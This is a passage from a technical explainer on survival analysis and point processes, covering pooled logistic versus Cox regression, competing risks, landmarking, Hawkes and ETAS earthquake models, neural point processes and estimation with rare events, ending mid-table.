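An event is less likely to fall in a shorter time slot, so the two models converge as the slots shrink. Craig and colleagues prove a version of this for their stacked data, which has rows only at event times. When the odds are small enough to ignore next to 1, each event's contribution to the logistic likelihood reduces to its factor in Cox's partial likelihood, and the fitted time terms reduce to Breslow's estimate of the baseline hazard.

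The best-known comparison uses data from the Framingham Heart Study, which has followed residents of a Massachusetts town since 1948. Its researchers measured risk factors every two years and recorded who developed cardiovascular disease before the next examination. D'Agostino, Lee and colleagues pooled these intervals into one logistic regression in *Relation of pooled logistic regression to time dependent cox regression analysis* (1990). Their results were close to those of a Cox model with changing risk factors, over a range of sample sizes and event proportions typical of the study. *Logistic regression in survival analysis* (1985) had already illustrated the approach with Framingham data.

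Ngwa, Cabral and colleagues (2016), in *A comparison of time dependent Cox regression, pooled logistic regression*, compared the two methods under conditions where their results should differ. They simulated datasets of 1,000 people over up to six five-year intervals, with a true coefficient of 1 for a risk factor that changed over time.

| People who have the event | Cox model | Pooled logistic with a time term | Pooled logistic without a time term |
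|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.003 | 1.027 | 1.091 |
| 50% | 1.002 | 1.109 | 1.109 |
| 90% | 1.002 | 1.255 | 1.342 |

The time term was linear, which may explain some of the remaining gap. In real data on 2,262 children of the original Framingham participants, only 3.7% had a heart attack in 26 years, and the models gave nearly the same estimates. The coefficient for the logarithm of triglycerides, a blood fat, was 0.611 in the time-adjusted logistic regression and 0.618 in the Cox model.

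A logistic model may give accurate slot probabilities even when its coefficient is larger than the hazard model's, because odds ratios and hazard ratios are different quantities. The difference matters most when someone reads an odds ratio as a hazard ratio. That mistake is even riskier when the logistic model uses one yes/no label for the whole follow-up period. *A comparison of Cox and logistic regression*, a study of genetic variants and heart disease, found that the two ratios diverge as follow-up lengthens and more people develop the disease.

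Analysts who want hazard ratios from wide slots can use the complementary log-log link, which makes ln(−ln(1 − p)) a linear function of the features. *Multivariate Augmented Prediction-Powered Survival Inference for EHR Association Studies* (2026) uses this link with unit-period data from health records. If hazards are proportional and features stay fixed within each slot, the coefficients are log hazard ratios at any slot width.

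*Consistent and robust inference in hazard probability and odds models* (2020) warns that pooled logistic regression can perform badly in finite samples when slots are very short and each has its own time term. The analyst can replace the separate terms with a smooth function of time. *Estimating equations for causal survival analysis with pooled logistic regression* (2025) notes that slots as fine as the study's own measurement of time lose nothing, so they don't need to be any finer.

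### Proportional hazards

The Cox model assumes that one unit's hazard is always a constant multiple θ of another's, so the first unit's survival function is the second's raised to the power θ. The two survival curves never cross, and the unit with the higher hazard is more likely to have the event by any horizon. Chen writes that this proportional hazards assumption often fails in practice.

Suppose newly overhauled pumps fail at twice the normal rate for six months and at half the normal rate for the next six. If failures are rare and the normal rate is constant, a Cox model fitted to the year's data gives a hazard ratio of about 1.25. Its forecast for the whole year is about right, but it predicts too few failures in the first six months and too many in the last six. Neither a one-year classifier nor a test of only the one-year total would reveal this error.

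Cox checked the proportional hazards assumption by letting the hazard ratio change with time. In the leukaemia data, the 95% interval for the change in the logarithm of the ratio was −0.12 to 0.14 per week. The data are consistent with proportional hazards, as Cox concluded, but the interval is wide enough to include a 70% fall or a quadrupling of the ratio over ten weeks.

The accelerated failure time model assumes instead that a feature speeds up or slows down ageing. If heat makes pumps age twice as fast, every lifetime is half as long, which is easier to turn into a date than a doubled hazard. In the Weibull model the two descriptions are equivalent, because ageing twice as fast multiplies the hazard by 2^k at every age. Cox notes that one cannot then distinguish them from failure times alone.

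### Independent censoring

All of these models also assume independent censoring. Cox calls this a "rather strong assumption" and adds that testing it requires supplementary information. The 5.9% estimate for the pumps depends on it. Without it, the figure could be anywhere from 4.8%, if none of the 364 censored pumps failed later in the year, to (48 + 364)/1000 = 41.2%, if all of them did.

Smaller departures from the assumption are plausible, even though the upper limit is far-fetched. When events are rare, censored units often far outnumber them, so even a modest excess of failures among the censored units can change the estimate a lot.

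### Hidden differences between units

A hazard can fall over time even when no unit's hazard does. Vaupel and Yashin (1985), in *Heterogeneity's Ruses*, show this with two groups, each with a constant hazard. At the start, 80% of the population has a hazard of 0.06 and the other 20% has a hazard of 0.01. If π(t) is the high-hazard group's share of the units still at risk, the overall hazard is

h(t) = π(t) × 0.06 + (1 − π(t)) × 0.01

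The high-hazard units fail sooner, so π(t) shrinks:

| Time | High-hazard share of the survivors | Overall hazard |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 0.050 |
| 25 | 53% | 0.037 |
| 50 | 25% | 0.022 |
| 75 | 9% | 0.014 |

A Weibull model fitted to these data would have a shape parameter below 1, which means the hazard falls with age. This is the right forecast for a randomly chosen survivor, because a unit that has lasted this long is more likely to belong to the low-hazard group. An analyst might wrongly conclude that individual units grow sturdier with age. The forecast becomes wrong when the mix of units changes. If an owner starts buying only the sturdier make of pump, the hazard stays at 0.01 from the first day.

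Hidden differences in risk can also make hazards look non-proportional. Vaupel and Yashin describe two populations, each with a frail group and a robust group. The robust groups have the same death rate, but the frail group in the disadvantaged population dies faster than its counterpart. At older ages, few of the disadvantaged population's frail members are left, so its overall death rate can fall below the advantaged population's, even though neither of its groups ever had a lower death rate than its counterpart.

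### Units that never have the event

In the exponential and Weibull models, survival falls to zero, so every unit eventually has the event. The mixture cure model described earlier drops this assumption. If p is the susceptible fraction and f₁(t) is the density of event times among the susceptible units, the overall hazard is

h(t) = p × f₁(t) / S(t)

This is the two-group mixture again, with a hazard of zero in one group. In another of Vaupel and Yashin's examples, 95% of the population has a hazard of 0.002 × t, which rises steadily, and 5% is immune. The overall hazard rises to about 0.064 near time 44 and then falls to 0.010 by time 75, when only 6% of the survivors are susceptible. They suggest that divorce rates, which rise and then fall with the length of a marriage, could follow this pattern even if no couple's risk ever declines.

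When some units are immune, the mean event time is infinite, and if fewer than half are susceptible, there is no median either. The forecaster can still give the probability of an event by each date, or a median for the susceptible units alone.

### Competing risks

Sometimes another event makes the event of interest impossible. A coma patient may die before waking, and an owner may scrap a pump before it fails. These are competing risks. Each cause j has its own hazard hⱼ(t), the rate at which it strikes units that have had none of the events. The probability that cause j strikes by time t is

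Fⱼ(t) = ∫₀ᵗ hⱼ(u) × S(u) du

where S(u) is the probability of having escaped every cause until u.

Suppose pumps fail at a rate of 0.1 per year and owners scrap working pumps at a rate of 0.3 per year. The probability that a pump fails in service within five years is 0.1/0.4 × (1 − exp(−2)) = 22%. An analyst who treats scrapping as ordinary censoring gets 1 − exp(−0.5) = 39%, which is the probability of failure if nobody scrapped pumps and the failure rate stayed the same. Someone stocking spare parts needs the 22% figure.

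*Fifty Years of the Cox Model* (2023) describes two ways to include features. One is to model each cause's hazard and combine the hazards with the formula above, and the other is to define a hazard tied directly to Fⱼ(t). The first shows how a feature affects each cause. In the second, a feature that only makes scrapping more likely appears to protect against failure. It does lower the probability of failure, but only because more pumps are scrapped first.

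### Features that change over time

The Cox model can use a feature that changes over time, such as vibration, by comparing the current readings of all units at risk whenever one fails. As with unit-period data, though, forecasting further ahead requires future readings. In *Landmarking 2.0*, Putter and van Houwelingen (2021) therefore call such a model "helpful in understanding biology, but useless in predicting the future". Age is an exception, since its future values are known.

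Joint modelling fills this gap by modelling the future path of the feature together with the hazard. A typical version gives each unit its own straight line, with random variation around it, and makes the hazard depend on the line's current height. The survival forecast at time s for a further period w is an average over the possible paths X(t), given the readings so far:

P(T > s + w | T > s, readings up to s) = E[ exp( −∫ h₀(t) exp(βX(t)) dt ) ], with the integral from s to s + w

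Suppose a pump with a vibration reading of 4 has a 1% hazard per quarter, and each additional unit of vibration multiplies the hazard by 1.5. If the reading stays at 4, the probability of failure within four quarters is 3.9%. If it rises by one unit each quarter, the probability is 7.9%. A joint model averages the failure probability over such paths, weighting each path by how likely it is.

Landmarking avoids modelling the path. At each landmark, the moment of a forecast, the analyst summarises the history of every unit still at risk, for example by its latest reading and recent trend, and fits a new model relating this summary to what happened next. For the pump, the model would estimate how often earlier pumps with a reading of 4 and a rising trend failed in the next four quarters. Analysts usually use a Cox model and cut off follow-up at the horizon to limit the error if hazards are not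 proportional, but a fixed-horizon or time-slot classifier could be used instead.

Whether joint models or landmarking works better depends mostly on whether the path model is right. Putter and van Houwelingen report that, in earlier simulations, joint models were more efficient when the data followed the assumed model but could do worse than landmarking when the average path was wrong. *Dynamic Predictions with Time-Dependent Covariates in Survival Analysis* (2013) argues that landmarking also makes strong assumptions about the path. This criticism is fair for the simplest version of landmarking, which treats the last reading as current. If the last vibration check was eleven months ago, the reading may be a poor guide to the pump's condition today.

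One repair is to add the age of the last reading as a feature. Ferrer, Putter and Proust-Lima (2017), in *Individual dynamic predictions using landmarking and joint modelling*, describe a two-stage version, which fits a path model to the readings up to the landmark and then uses that model's estimate of the current value. Putter and van Houwelingen go further by including the expected future readings of surviving units in the landmark model. They illustrate the method with a blood-clotting index in 488 patients with liver cirrhosis.

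*Software Application Profile* presents dynamicLM, a program for landmarking. In the paper's simulations, ignoring a competing event made the model worse at ranking patients by risk, and the effect grew at later landmarks. dynamicLM fitted its models in under 0.1 seconds, while one joint-modelling package took more than 240 seconds.

Forecasts from separate landmark models may be inconsistent with one another because no single model links the feature to the hazard at all times. A joint model provides that link. Landmarking also fits each model only to the units still at risk at its landmark, so when events are rare, the data for later models may include very few of them.

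## Point processes and the conditional intensity

In a point process, the main feature that changes over time is the history of events. Unlike a survival model that depends on future vibration readings, a point process can generate the future values it needs by adding each simulated event to the history before simulating the next.

The conditional intensity λ(t) is the expected rate of events at time t given the history, meaning all events before t. Over a very short time Δ, the expected number of events is about λ(t)Δ. This is also roughly the probability of one event, provided that two events never happen at the same instant. Rasmussen (2018), in *Lecture Notes*, defines the conditional intensity as the hazard of the next event:

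λ(t) = f(t) / (1 − F(t))

Here f is the density of the next event's time and F(t) is the probability that it happens by t, both given all earlier events. After each event, a new hazard applies.

### The likelihood of a record

Suppose a record runs from time 0 to time T and contains n events, at times t₁ to tₙ. Given the events up to tᵢ₋₁, the density of the next event's time is the usual product of hazard and survival:

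f(tᵢ) = λ(tᵢ) × exp(−∫ λ(u) du), with the integral from tᵢ₋₁ to tᵢ

The record ends with a stretch in which nothing happens. It contributes exp(−∫ λ(u) du), with the integral from tₙ to T, just as a censored unit contributes its survival probability. Multiplying all these factors joins the separate integrals into one:

log L = Σ log λ(tᵢ) − ∫₀ᵀ λ(t) dt

The sum increases with the intensity at the moments when events happened. The integral, which is subtracted, increases with the intensity at all times, including when no events happened, so raising the rate everywhere doesn't necessarily improve a model's likelihood.

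With a constant rate λ, the formula becomes n log λ − λT, which is largest at λ = n/T. As Rasmussen notes, this estimate depends only on the number of events, not on when they happened.

### Poisson, renewal and Hawkes processes

In a Poisson process, past events do not affect the intensity. It may vary over time, for example if pumps fail more often in summer, but a failure yesterday does not change the intensity today.

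In a renewal process, the gaps between events are independent draws from the same distribution, so the intensity depends only on the time since the last event. It equals h(t − t_last), where h is the hazard of a single gap. This suits a pump that every repair returns to new condition. Any of the lifetime models above can describe the gaps. The exponential model gives a constant-rate Poisson process. Compared with that process, a Weibull model spaces events more evenly if its shape parameter is above 1 and clusters them if it is below 1.

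In a Hawkes process, every past event adds to the rate:

λ(t) = μ + Σ φ(t − tᵢ), summed over all events before t

The background rate μ accounts for events that arise on their own. The kernel φ describes how much an event raises the rate and how quickly the effect fades. The area under the kernel is the branching ratio, the average number of events that one event triggers directly. Zhou, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Advances in Temporal Point Processes*, note that this ratio must be below 1, or the number of events can explode.

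### A Hawkes forecast

With a background rate of 0.01 events a day and the kernel φ(t) = 0.05 × exp(−0.1t), each event immediately raises the rate by 0.05 a day, and this increase halves about every seven days. The branching ratio is 0.05/0.1 = 0.5, so each event directly triggers half an event on average. Those events trigger others in turn, so a background event starts a cluster of 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2 events on average. The long-run mean rate is therefore 0.02 a day, or one event every 50 days.

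To get the probability of at least one event in the next seven days, we only need the intensity up to the next event. Until then nothing new can raise the rate, so the survival formula applies exactly:

P(at least one event in 7 days) = 1 − exp(−∫₀⁷ λ(t) dt)

| Situation | Integral over 7 days | Probability of an event |
|---|---|---|
| After a long quiet period | 0.070 | 6.8% |
| Constant rate with the same long-run mean | 0.140 | 13.1% |
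| Just after an isolated event | 0.322 | 27.5% |
| Just after an event that followed two others, 3 and 5 days earlier | 0.661 | 48.4% |

The constant-rate forecast is about twice the Hawkes forecast after a quiet period and less than half of it just after an event. A renewal process could give different forecasts for these two situations, but it would give the same forecast in the last two rows because an event has just happened in both.

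The likelihood shows which of two models fits a record better. Suppose events happen on days 60, 62, 65 and 150 of a 200-day record, and none happened before the record began. The constant-rate model has an intensity of 0.02 events per day throughout.

| Day of the event | Hawkes intensity just before it | Integral of the Hawkes intensity since the previous event |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.010 | 0.60 |
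| 62 | 0.051 | 0.11 |
| 65 | 0.077 | 0.27 |
| 150 | 0.010 | 2.02 |

Over the 200 days, the intensity integrates to 4.0 in both models, so the penalty is the same. The log intensities at the events add up to −14.7 for the Hawkes process and −15.6 for the constant rate, which makes the record about two and a half times as likely under the Hawkes process. The Hawkes process does better on the events of days 62 and 65 but worse on those of days 60 and 150, which followed long quiet periods. Four events are too few to establish which model is better.

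The integrals in the last column provide a check on a fitted model. If the model is right, they are independent draws from an exponential distribution with mean 1, however unevenly the events are spaced in calendar time. Ogata (2013), in *A Prospect of Earthquake Prediction Research*, plots the number of events against the running total of the integral and looks for departures from a straight line. Rasmussen cautions that a model may pass such a check too easily on the data used to fit it.

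### Simulating futures by thinning

Many forecasts have no formula as simple as the one above. In the seven days after an isolated event, for example, the expected number of events is 0.376 rather than 0.322, because new events trigger further ones. The probability of three or more events within a month is harder still to calculate by hand. Forecasters therefore simulate many possible futures, often with the thinning algorithm that Ogata published in 1981:

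1. Choose a bound B that the intensity cannot exceed before the next event. In the Hawkes example the intensity falls between events, so its current value will do.
2. Draw a waiting time from an exponential distribution with rate B, and move the clock forward by that amount. Stop if this passes the horizon.
3. Compute the intensity λ at the new time, and accept the candidate as an event with probability λ/B.
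4. If the candidate is accepted, add it to the history, which raises the intensity. In either case, go back to step 1 from the new time.

Just after an isolated event, B is 0.06. If the first draw is five days, the intensity has fallen to 0.040 by then, so the algorithm accepts the candidate with 67% probability. B then becomes 0.090 after an acceptance or 0.040 after a rejection.

Each run gives one possible future. Over many runs, the share with at least one event in seven days approaches 27.5%. The same runs also give the probability of an event within 30 days (about 54%), of three events within a month, or of any other outcome of interest. Any future with an event within seven days also has one within 30, so forecasts from the same runs cannot contradict each other, as those from separately trained classifiers can.

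Estimating the probability of a rare outcome by simulation requires many runs. *Design and Implementation of a 25-Yr Pseudoprospective Earthquake Forecasting Experiment in China* (2025) generated 100,000 simulated earthquake catalogues for each monthly forecast. An outcome with a probability of 1 in 10,000 would appear in about ten of them, so the standard error of its estimated probability would be roughly a third of the estimate.

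If the bound B is too low, the algorithm produces too few events when the intensity is highest. In *Flexible Intensities Matter*, Mehrtens, Büttner and Stegle (2026) reran an earlier benchmark with new settings and obtained smaller timing errors than originally reported. They attribute the difference partly to bounds that were too low in the original benchmark. Their own software uses inversion, which needs no bound. It draws a number from an exponential distribution with mean 1 and finds the time at which the integral of the intensity reaches that number. In the example above, a draw of 0.322 would put the next event on day 7. Inversion is slower when the integral has no formula and the computer has to approximate it.

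### The ETAS formula

ETAS, the seismologists' aftershock model, is a Hawkes process in which larger earthquakes trigger more aftershocks. Ogata, who introduced it in the 1980s, writes its intensity as

λ(t) = μ + Σ K × exp(α(Mᵢ − M₀)) / (t − tᵢ + c)ᵖ

The sum covers all earlier earthquakes, with times tᵢ and magnitudes Mᵢ. The background rate μ is the rate of earthquakes that were not triggered by earlier ones, such as those caused by slow tectonic loading. M₀ is a reference magnitude, often the smallest in the catalogue, and K sets the overall level of triggering. The exponential term makes the number of aftershocks grow with magnitude. With α = 1.8, an earthquake triggers about six times as many aftershocks as one that is one magnitude unit smaller.

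The denominator is the Omori–Utsu law, under which the aftershock rate falls as a power of the time since the earthquake. The constant c keeps the rate finite at the start, and p sets how fast it decays. If p is 1.1 and c is tiny, the rate falls by a factor of about 160 between day 1 and day 100, compared with about 20,000 for the exponential kernel in the earlier example. A power law therefore allows very long sequences, and Ogata mentions some that followed the law for more than 120 years.

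ETAS usually draws magnitudes from the Gutenberg–Richter law, under which earthquakes become about ten times rarer with each step up in magnitude. The draws do not depend on earlier earthquakes. In a catalogue that starts at magnitude 3, about 1 earthquake in 100 would then reach magnitude 5 and 1 in 10,000 would reach magnitude 7. This is how ETAS can forecast large earthquakes from a catalogue with hardly any of them. It learns the timing from the many small ones and assumes that a fixed share will be large. Whether magnitudes really are independent of the past is still under debate, according to Zhuang and Sornette (2026), in *How to quantify earthquake predictability?*

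The same paper gives the branching ratio as Aβ/(β − α), where A is the average number of aftershocks that an earthquake at the threshold magnitude triggers directly. The constant β describes how fast earthquakes become rarer as magnitude increases, and is 2.3 if they become ten times rarer with each unit of magnitude. With A = 0.15 and α = 1.8, the branching ratio is 0.69, so the long-run rate is about 3.2 times the background rate. The branching ratio is higher than A because the few large earthquakes trigger more aftershocks, which raises the overall mean.

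When α is more than half of β, as it is here, the variance of the number of direct aftershocks is infinite unless the model limits the largest magnitudes. A few extreme simulated futures can then dominate the average count, so the spread of the counts is more informative than their mean.

To forecast locations as well as times, seismologists add distance to the kernel. Stockman, Lawson and Werner (2024), in *EarthquakeNPP*, use a version that, with one exponent renamed, is

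g(t, r, m) = k × exp(a(m − M_c)) × exp(−t/τ) / [ (t + c)^(1 + ω) × (r² + d × exp(γ(m − M_c)))^q ]

Here t is the time since the triggering earthquake, r is the distance from it, m is its magnitude and M_c is the smallest magnitude in the data. The parameters a and 1 + ω correspond to α and p in Ogata's formula. The term with d and γ makes the aftershock zone wider for larger earthquakes, and q controls how quickly the rate falls with distance. The factor exp(−t/τ) eventually makes the rate fall faster than the slow decay alone would. *Forecasting the full distribution of earthquake numbers is fair, robust and better* (2019) explains that this factor keeps the total number of aftershocks finite even when ω is negative.

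### Where ETAS fits badly

Agencies in California, New Zealand, Italy, Japan and Switzerland have adopted ETAS for operational forecasts, but seismologists widely accept that it is not a correct description of earthquakes. In ETAS, an earthquake can only raise the rate of later ones. As Stockman and colleagues point out, ETAS therefore cannot represent an earthquake that relieves stress and makes others less likely. Subtracting an earthquake's contribution instead of adding it could make the rate negative. Rasmussen describes a self-correcting process whose rate stays positive. The rate climbs steadily, and each event multiplies it by a constant between 0 and 1.

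The standard spatial kernel is also circular, while real aftershocks tend to line up along the fault. Zhu (2026), in *Earthquake Aftershock Forecasting using Conditional Generative Models*, notes that an ETAS forecast in the first hours after a large earthquake is a nearly circular halo. The forecast takes on the shape of the fault only as aftershocks accumulate and each adds its own halo. Ogata's space-time version fits ellipses to the aftershocks of selected large earthquakes, using the first hour of data when forecasting. *Magnitude Of Earthquakes Controls The Size Distribution Of Their Triggered Events* (2019) lists treating long ruptures as points among the known sources of bias in ETAS parameters.

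Aftershock counts also vary far more than the formula allows. Ogata cites two magnitude 6.8 earthquakes near each other whose counts of aftershocks of magnitude 4 or more differed by a factor of six to seven. Under ETAS, both have the same expected number of directly triggered aftershocks. Ogata's hierarchical version lets the parameters vary by location, but this may be little help for two earthquakes so close together.

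Some of the trouble comes from incomplete data. After a large earthquake, overlapping seismic signals hide many small aftershocks, and the likelihood is calculated as if they had not happened. *Embracing Data Incompleteness for Better Earthquake Forecasting* (2021) notes that nearly all applications of ETAS nonetheless assume a single detection threshold for the whole training period. To measure the effect, *Bayesian modelling of the temporal evolution of seismicity using the ETAS.inlabru R-package* (2022) simulated a 1,000-day catalogue with a magnitude-6.7 earthquake on day 500. Removing small events from the period just after that earthquake changed the fitted triggering function so much that the paper warns operational forecasters not to ignore the bias.

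Researchers disagree about whether ETAS reproduces foreshocks. Stockman and colleagues list them among the features it misses. Zhuang and Sornette respond to such claims that the mismatch seems to depend on the analyst's choices, such as fitting the model to quiet periods or using catalogues with missing events. They cite many studies in which foreshocks were broadly consistent with ETAS. An earthquake can only be identified as a foreshock after a larger one has followed, so the comparison has to select foreshocks in hindsight in the same way from real and simulated catalogues.

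### Neural point processes

An ordinary Hawkes process adds up the effects of past events, so it cannot represent two earthquakes that together destabilise a fault neither would have moved alone. Neural point processes replace the sum with a learned summary of the history. A network turns each event into a list of numbers based on its time and type, and an encoder (usually a recurrent network or a transformer) compresses the sequence into a single list. An output layer converts this summary and the time since the last event into an intensity. Training typically maximises the same log-likelihood as before.

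Mehrtens and colleagues give a simple example of when this flexibility matters. In a dataset of taxi trips, pick-ups and drop-offs alternate, so a model has to lower the rate of pick-ups after each pick-up. A Hawkes process with positive kernels cannot do this. A neural model can, and so can a Hawkes process that allows negative kernels and passes their sum through a function that keeps the rate positive.

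The output layer affects a model's accuracy and how much computation training takes. Many models use softplus, a smooth function that turns any number into a positive one. The integral in the likelihood then has no exact formula, so the computer must approximate it throughout training. Mehrtens and colleagues also test an output layer that builds the intensity from straight-line segments, which makes the integral easy to compute. Some neural models for earthquakes replace only the kernel with a neural network and keep the sum over past events.

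A network can model the density of the time until the next event instead of the intensity. Zhou and colleagues show that the density and the intensity determine each other, so with perfect estimates the choice would make no difference.

In the Hawkes example, the intensity seven days after an isolated event is 0.035 a day if nothing has happened since. The gap density at seven days is 0.035 × 0.725 = 0.025 a day, because the probability of going seven days without an event is 72.5%. After a quiet week, a forecaster using the gap density has to divide it by 0.725 to get the intensity.

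IntensityFree, the gap-density model in the same comparison, uses a mixture of 64 log-normal distributions. Its likelihood needs no numerical integral, and simulating the next event takes a single draw. However, its prediction of the next event's type does not depend on when the event happens. A log-normal mixture also makes it certain that another event will eventually occur, whereas an intensity model allows some chance that none will if the total area under the intensity is finite.

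With either design, rounded timestamps can distort the likelihood. If a dataset records times to the nearest second, a flexible model can increase its likelihood without limit by placing ever narrower spikes on whole seconds. Mehrtens and colleagues recommend spreading the events randomly within the rounding interval or using a discrete-time model.

A learned encoder generally has more parameters than ETAS and no built-in formula for aftershock decay, which is a disadvantage when events are few. In Stockman and colleagues' tests on Californian catalogues, none of five neural models outperformed ETAS. Pretraining could reduce the need for data. *In-Context Learning of Temporal Point Processes with Foundation Inference Models* (Berghaus, Seifner and colleagues, 2025) describes a network trained on simulated processes with known intensities. Given some example sequences from a new dataset, the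 network estimates the intensity without further training. Like other intensity models, it forecasts several events ahead by simulating them one at a time, so an error in one simulated event can affect all the later ones.

### Survival models as point processes that stop

A survival model is a point process whose intensity drops to zero after the first event. For a pump that can fail only once, the intensity is the hazard h(t) until the failure and zero afterwards. The general log-likelihood then becomes

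- log h(t) − ∫₀ᵗ h(u) du = log f(t), for a pump that fails at time t
- −∫₀ᶜ h(u) du = log S(c), for a pump still working when observation stops at time c

These are the contributions of failed and censored units in survival analysis. Adding them over all pumps gives the full log-likelihood, if each pump's hazard does not depend on the others' failures. Mehrtens and colleagues use this connection in their software. For disease histories that record only the first diagnosis of each condition, they set a condition's intensity to zero after that diagnosis, so the same code handles both one-time and repeated events.

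Conversely, a survival model can describe repeated events by treating the gaps between them as lifetimes, with the last gap censored. If the model includes only the time since the last event, it is a renewal process. Adding the number of events in the past week and month, and updating those counts as time passes, brings it closer to a Hawkes process.

### Putting a point process into slots

Time slots turn a point process into a classifier. Suppose each slot has width Δ, short enough that it contains at most one event, and let y be 1 for slots with an event and 0 for the others. The probability of an event in a slot is about λΔ, and log(1 − λΔ) is about −λΔ. The yes/no log-likelihood is therefore approximately

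Σ [ y log(λΔ) − (1 − y) λΔ ] ≈ Σ log λ(tᵢ) − ∫ λ(t) dt + n log Δ

The last term does not depend on the model, so maximising this expression is the same as fitting the point process. Zhuang and Sornette quote a theorem about yes/no forecasts made at the start of each slot, for a stationary process with a known intensity. As the slots shrink, the forecasts' average log-score advantage over a constant base rate grows and approaches the continuous-time value.

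Wider slots can contain several events, and the analyst can model their number by count regression. *An estimation procedure for the Hawkes process* (2015) approximates the expected count Xₙ in slot n, given the earlier counts, as

E[Xₙ | earlier counts] ≈ Δμ + Σ Δ φ(kΔ) Xₙ₋ₖ, summed over k = 1, 2, …

The sum starts with the previous slot, so it leaves out events that trigger others within the same slot. Uda and Koyama (2026), in *Spatio-temporal coarse-grained Hawkes processes*, add this missing part. If an event is equally likely to fall anywhere in its slot, the average number of events that it triggers directly before the slot ends is

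φ₀ = (1/Δ) ∫₀^Δ ∫₀ᵗ φ(t − s) ds dt

For the Hawkes example, in which each event triggers 0.5 others in total, this gives:

| Slot width | Events triggered in the same slot | Share of all direct triggering |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.02 | 5% |
| 7 days | 0.14 | 28% |
| 30 days | 0.34 | 68% |

With monthly slots, about two thirds of the direct triggering occurs within a single slot, where a regression on earlier counts cannot detect it. In Uda and Koyama's approximation, this makes the regression's intercept too large by a factor of 1/(1 − φ₀). Using the intercept as the background rate would therefore overestimate that rate by 16% with weekly slots and 52% with monthly ones.

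In *A Monte Carlo EM Algorithm for the Parameter Estimation of Aggregated Hawkes*, Shlomovich, Adams and colleagues (2020) also warn that a likelihood that holds the intensity constant within each slot gives biased parameter estimates. Their alternative simulates exact event times that match the recorded counts, weights them by how plausible they are, and refits the model. It outperformed two simpler methods in all their simulations, though they simulated only 20 records for each set of parameters.

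Triggering within slots also makes counts more variable than they would be under a Poisson distribution. Given the earlier counts, the variance is about 1.35 times the mean for weekly slots and 2.3 times for monthly ones. A Poisson regression can therefore give the wrong probability of an event even when its mean is correct. In the week after an isolated event, the expected count is 0.376, which under a Poisson distribution implies a 31% chance of at least one event. The true chance is 27.5%, because clustering leaves more weeks with no events and more with several.

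Yes/no labels discard still more information, since a week with one event and a week with five get the same label. They also don't record when in the slot an event happened. An isolated event at the very start of last week implies an 18% chance of another this week, while one at the very end implies 27.5%. Stockman and colleagues object that a slot-based forecast can't take a new earthquake into account until the slot ends, and a damaging aftershock may come sooner.

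Pumps that fail once and independently don't trigger each other's failures, so wide time slots lose only the timing within each slot. Company defaults may trigger one another. If one company's default raises the risk that a creditor will default within weeks, a table with one row per company per year puts both defaults in the same year and doesn't show which came first.

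## What rarity does to estimation

The pump record has 3,300 pump-quarters but only 48 failures, and the precision of most estimates depends on the number of failures. The estimated failure rate is 1.5% per quarter. The standard error of its logarithm is about 1/√48 = 0.14, which gives a 95% interval of about 1.1% to 1.9%.

### Events carry the information

In logistic regression, a row with event probability π adds information about the coefficients in proportion to π(1 − π). When events are rare, 1 − π is close to 1, so the sum of π(1 − π) over all rows is close to the expected number of events. King and Zeng (2001), in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, add that π tends to be higher in the rows with events, so an additional event reduces the variance of the coefficient estimates more than an additional non-event does.

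Splitting the pump record into finer slots adds rows but no failures, and the standard error hardly changes:

| Slot width | Rows | Failures | Standard error of the log odds per slot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarter | 3,300 | 48 | 0.1454 |
| Week | about 43,000 | 48 | 0.1444 |
| Day | about 300,000 | 48 | 0.1443 |

Wang (2020), in *Logistic Regression for Massive Data with Rare Events*, proves that the error of the estimated coefficients shrinks with the square root of the number of events, not of the number of rows. In a simulation, Wang raised the number of rows from a thousand to a million while making events rarer, so the average number of events rose only from 20 to 160. The mean squared error of the slope fell by a factor of nine, close to the eightfold increase in events. *Nonuniform Negative Sampling and Log Odds Correction with Rare Events Data* (2021) extends the theorem to models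 whose log odds are not linear in the features.

Precision therefore suffers from having few events, which Weiss calls absolute rarity, not from a low event rate. Allison (2012), in *Logistic Regression for Rare Events*, considers 20 events in 1,000 rows a problem but 2,000 events in 100,000 rows ample, although the rate is 2% in both cases.

### What 48 failures leave open

Estimating a feature's effect means dividing the failures between groups. If half the pumps are heavily loaded and fail twice as often, about 32 failures come from that half and 16 from the other. The standard error of the log hazard ratio is then √(1/32 + 1/16) = 0.31, and the 95% interval for the ratio runs from 1.1 to 3.6. For an unusual type of seal with only two failures, the interval would run from a quarter of the estimate to four times it.

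The shape of the hazard is just as uncertain. The estimated quarterly hazards alternate between 1% and 2%, but if the true hazard were constant, about one record in eight would vary at least this much by chance. If the year were divided into weeks instead, about 20 of the 52 would have no failures, and a model with a separate hazard for each week would estimate a hazard of zero for those weeks.

A parametric model has fewer parameters to estimate, but its forecasts can still be imprecise. Suppose a Weibull model fitted to exact failure dates gave a shape of 1 and a one-year failure probability of 5.9%. With 48 failures, the 95% interval for the shape would be roughly 0.75 to 1.33. Over that range, the share of survivors that fail in the second year rises from 4% to 9%, and the median lifetime falls from 26 years to 6. This assumes that the Weibull form is right, which 48 failures can't establish.

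Clustered events provide less information about the long-run rate than the same number of independent events. In the earlier Hawkes example, each event directly triggers an average of half an event, and the variance of the count over long periods is four times its mean. An estimate of the long-run rate from 48 such events is therefore only as precise as one from 12 independent events, with a standard error of 0.29 on the log scale.

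The triggering kernel is even harder to estimate. Earlier events triggered about 24 of the 48 events, but the record doesn't show which ones. Under the exponential kernel, only 5% of directly triggered events, or about one in this record, occur more than 30 days after the event that triggered them. An analyst could hardly tell that kernel from one with a much longer tail, because events triggered after a long delay look like background events.

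### Small-sample bias and penalties

With few events, maximum likelihood estimates are also biased. King and Zeng derive a rough formula for the intercept when the slope is known:

bias ≈ (π̄ − 0.5) / (n π̄ (1 − π̄))

Here π̄ is the average event probability and n is the number of rows. For rare events this is about −1/(2 × number of events), which makes the predicted probabilities too low. For the pumps it is −0.01, which is negligible next to a standard error of 0.145. With five events it would be −0.1, compared with a standard error of about 0.45.

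King and Zeng argue that treating the estimated coefficients as exact also makes ordinary forecasts too low. Averaging over the uncertainty in the coefficients raises a small probability by a fraction equal to about half the variance of its log odds. The relative increase is 1% for the average pump and about 25% for a type of pump whose log odds have a standard error of 0.7.

In their simulations, King and Zeng compared ordinary logistic regression with a method that makes both corrections. They measured how much the corrections changed the relative risk between a high and a low value of one feature. The event counts below are the number of rows times the event rate.

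| Rows | Event rate | Events | Change in relative risk, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
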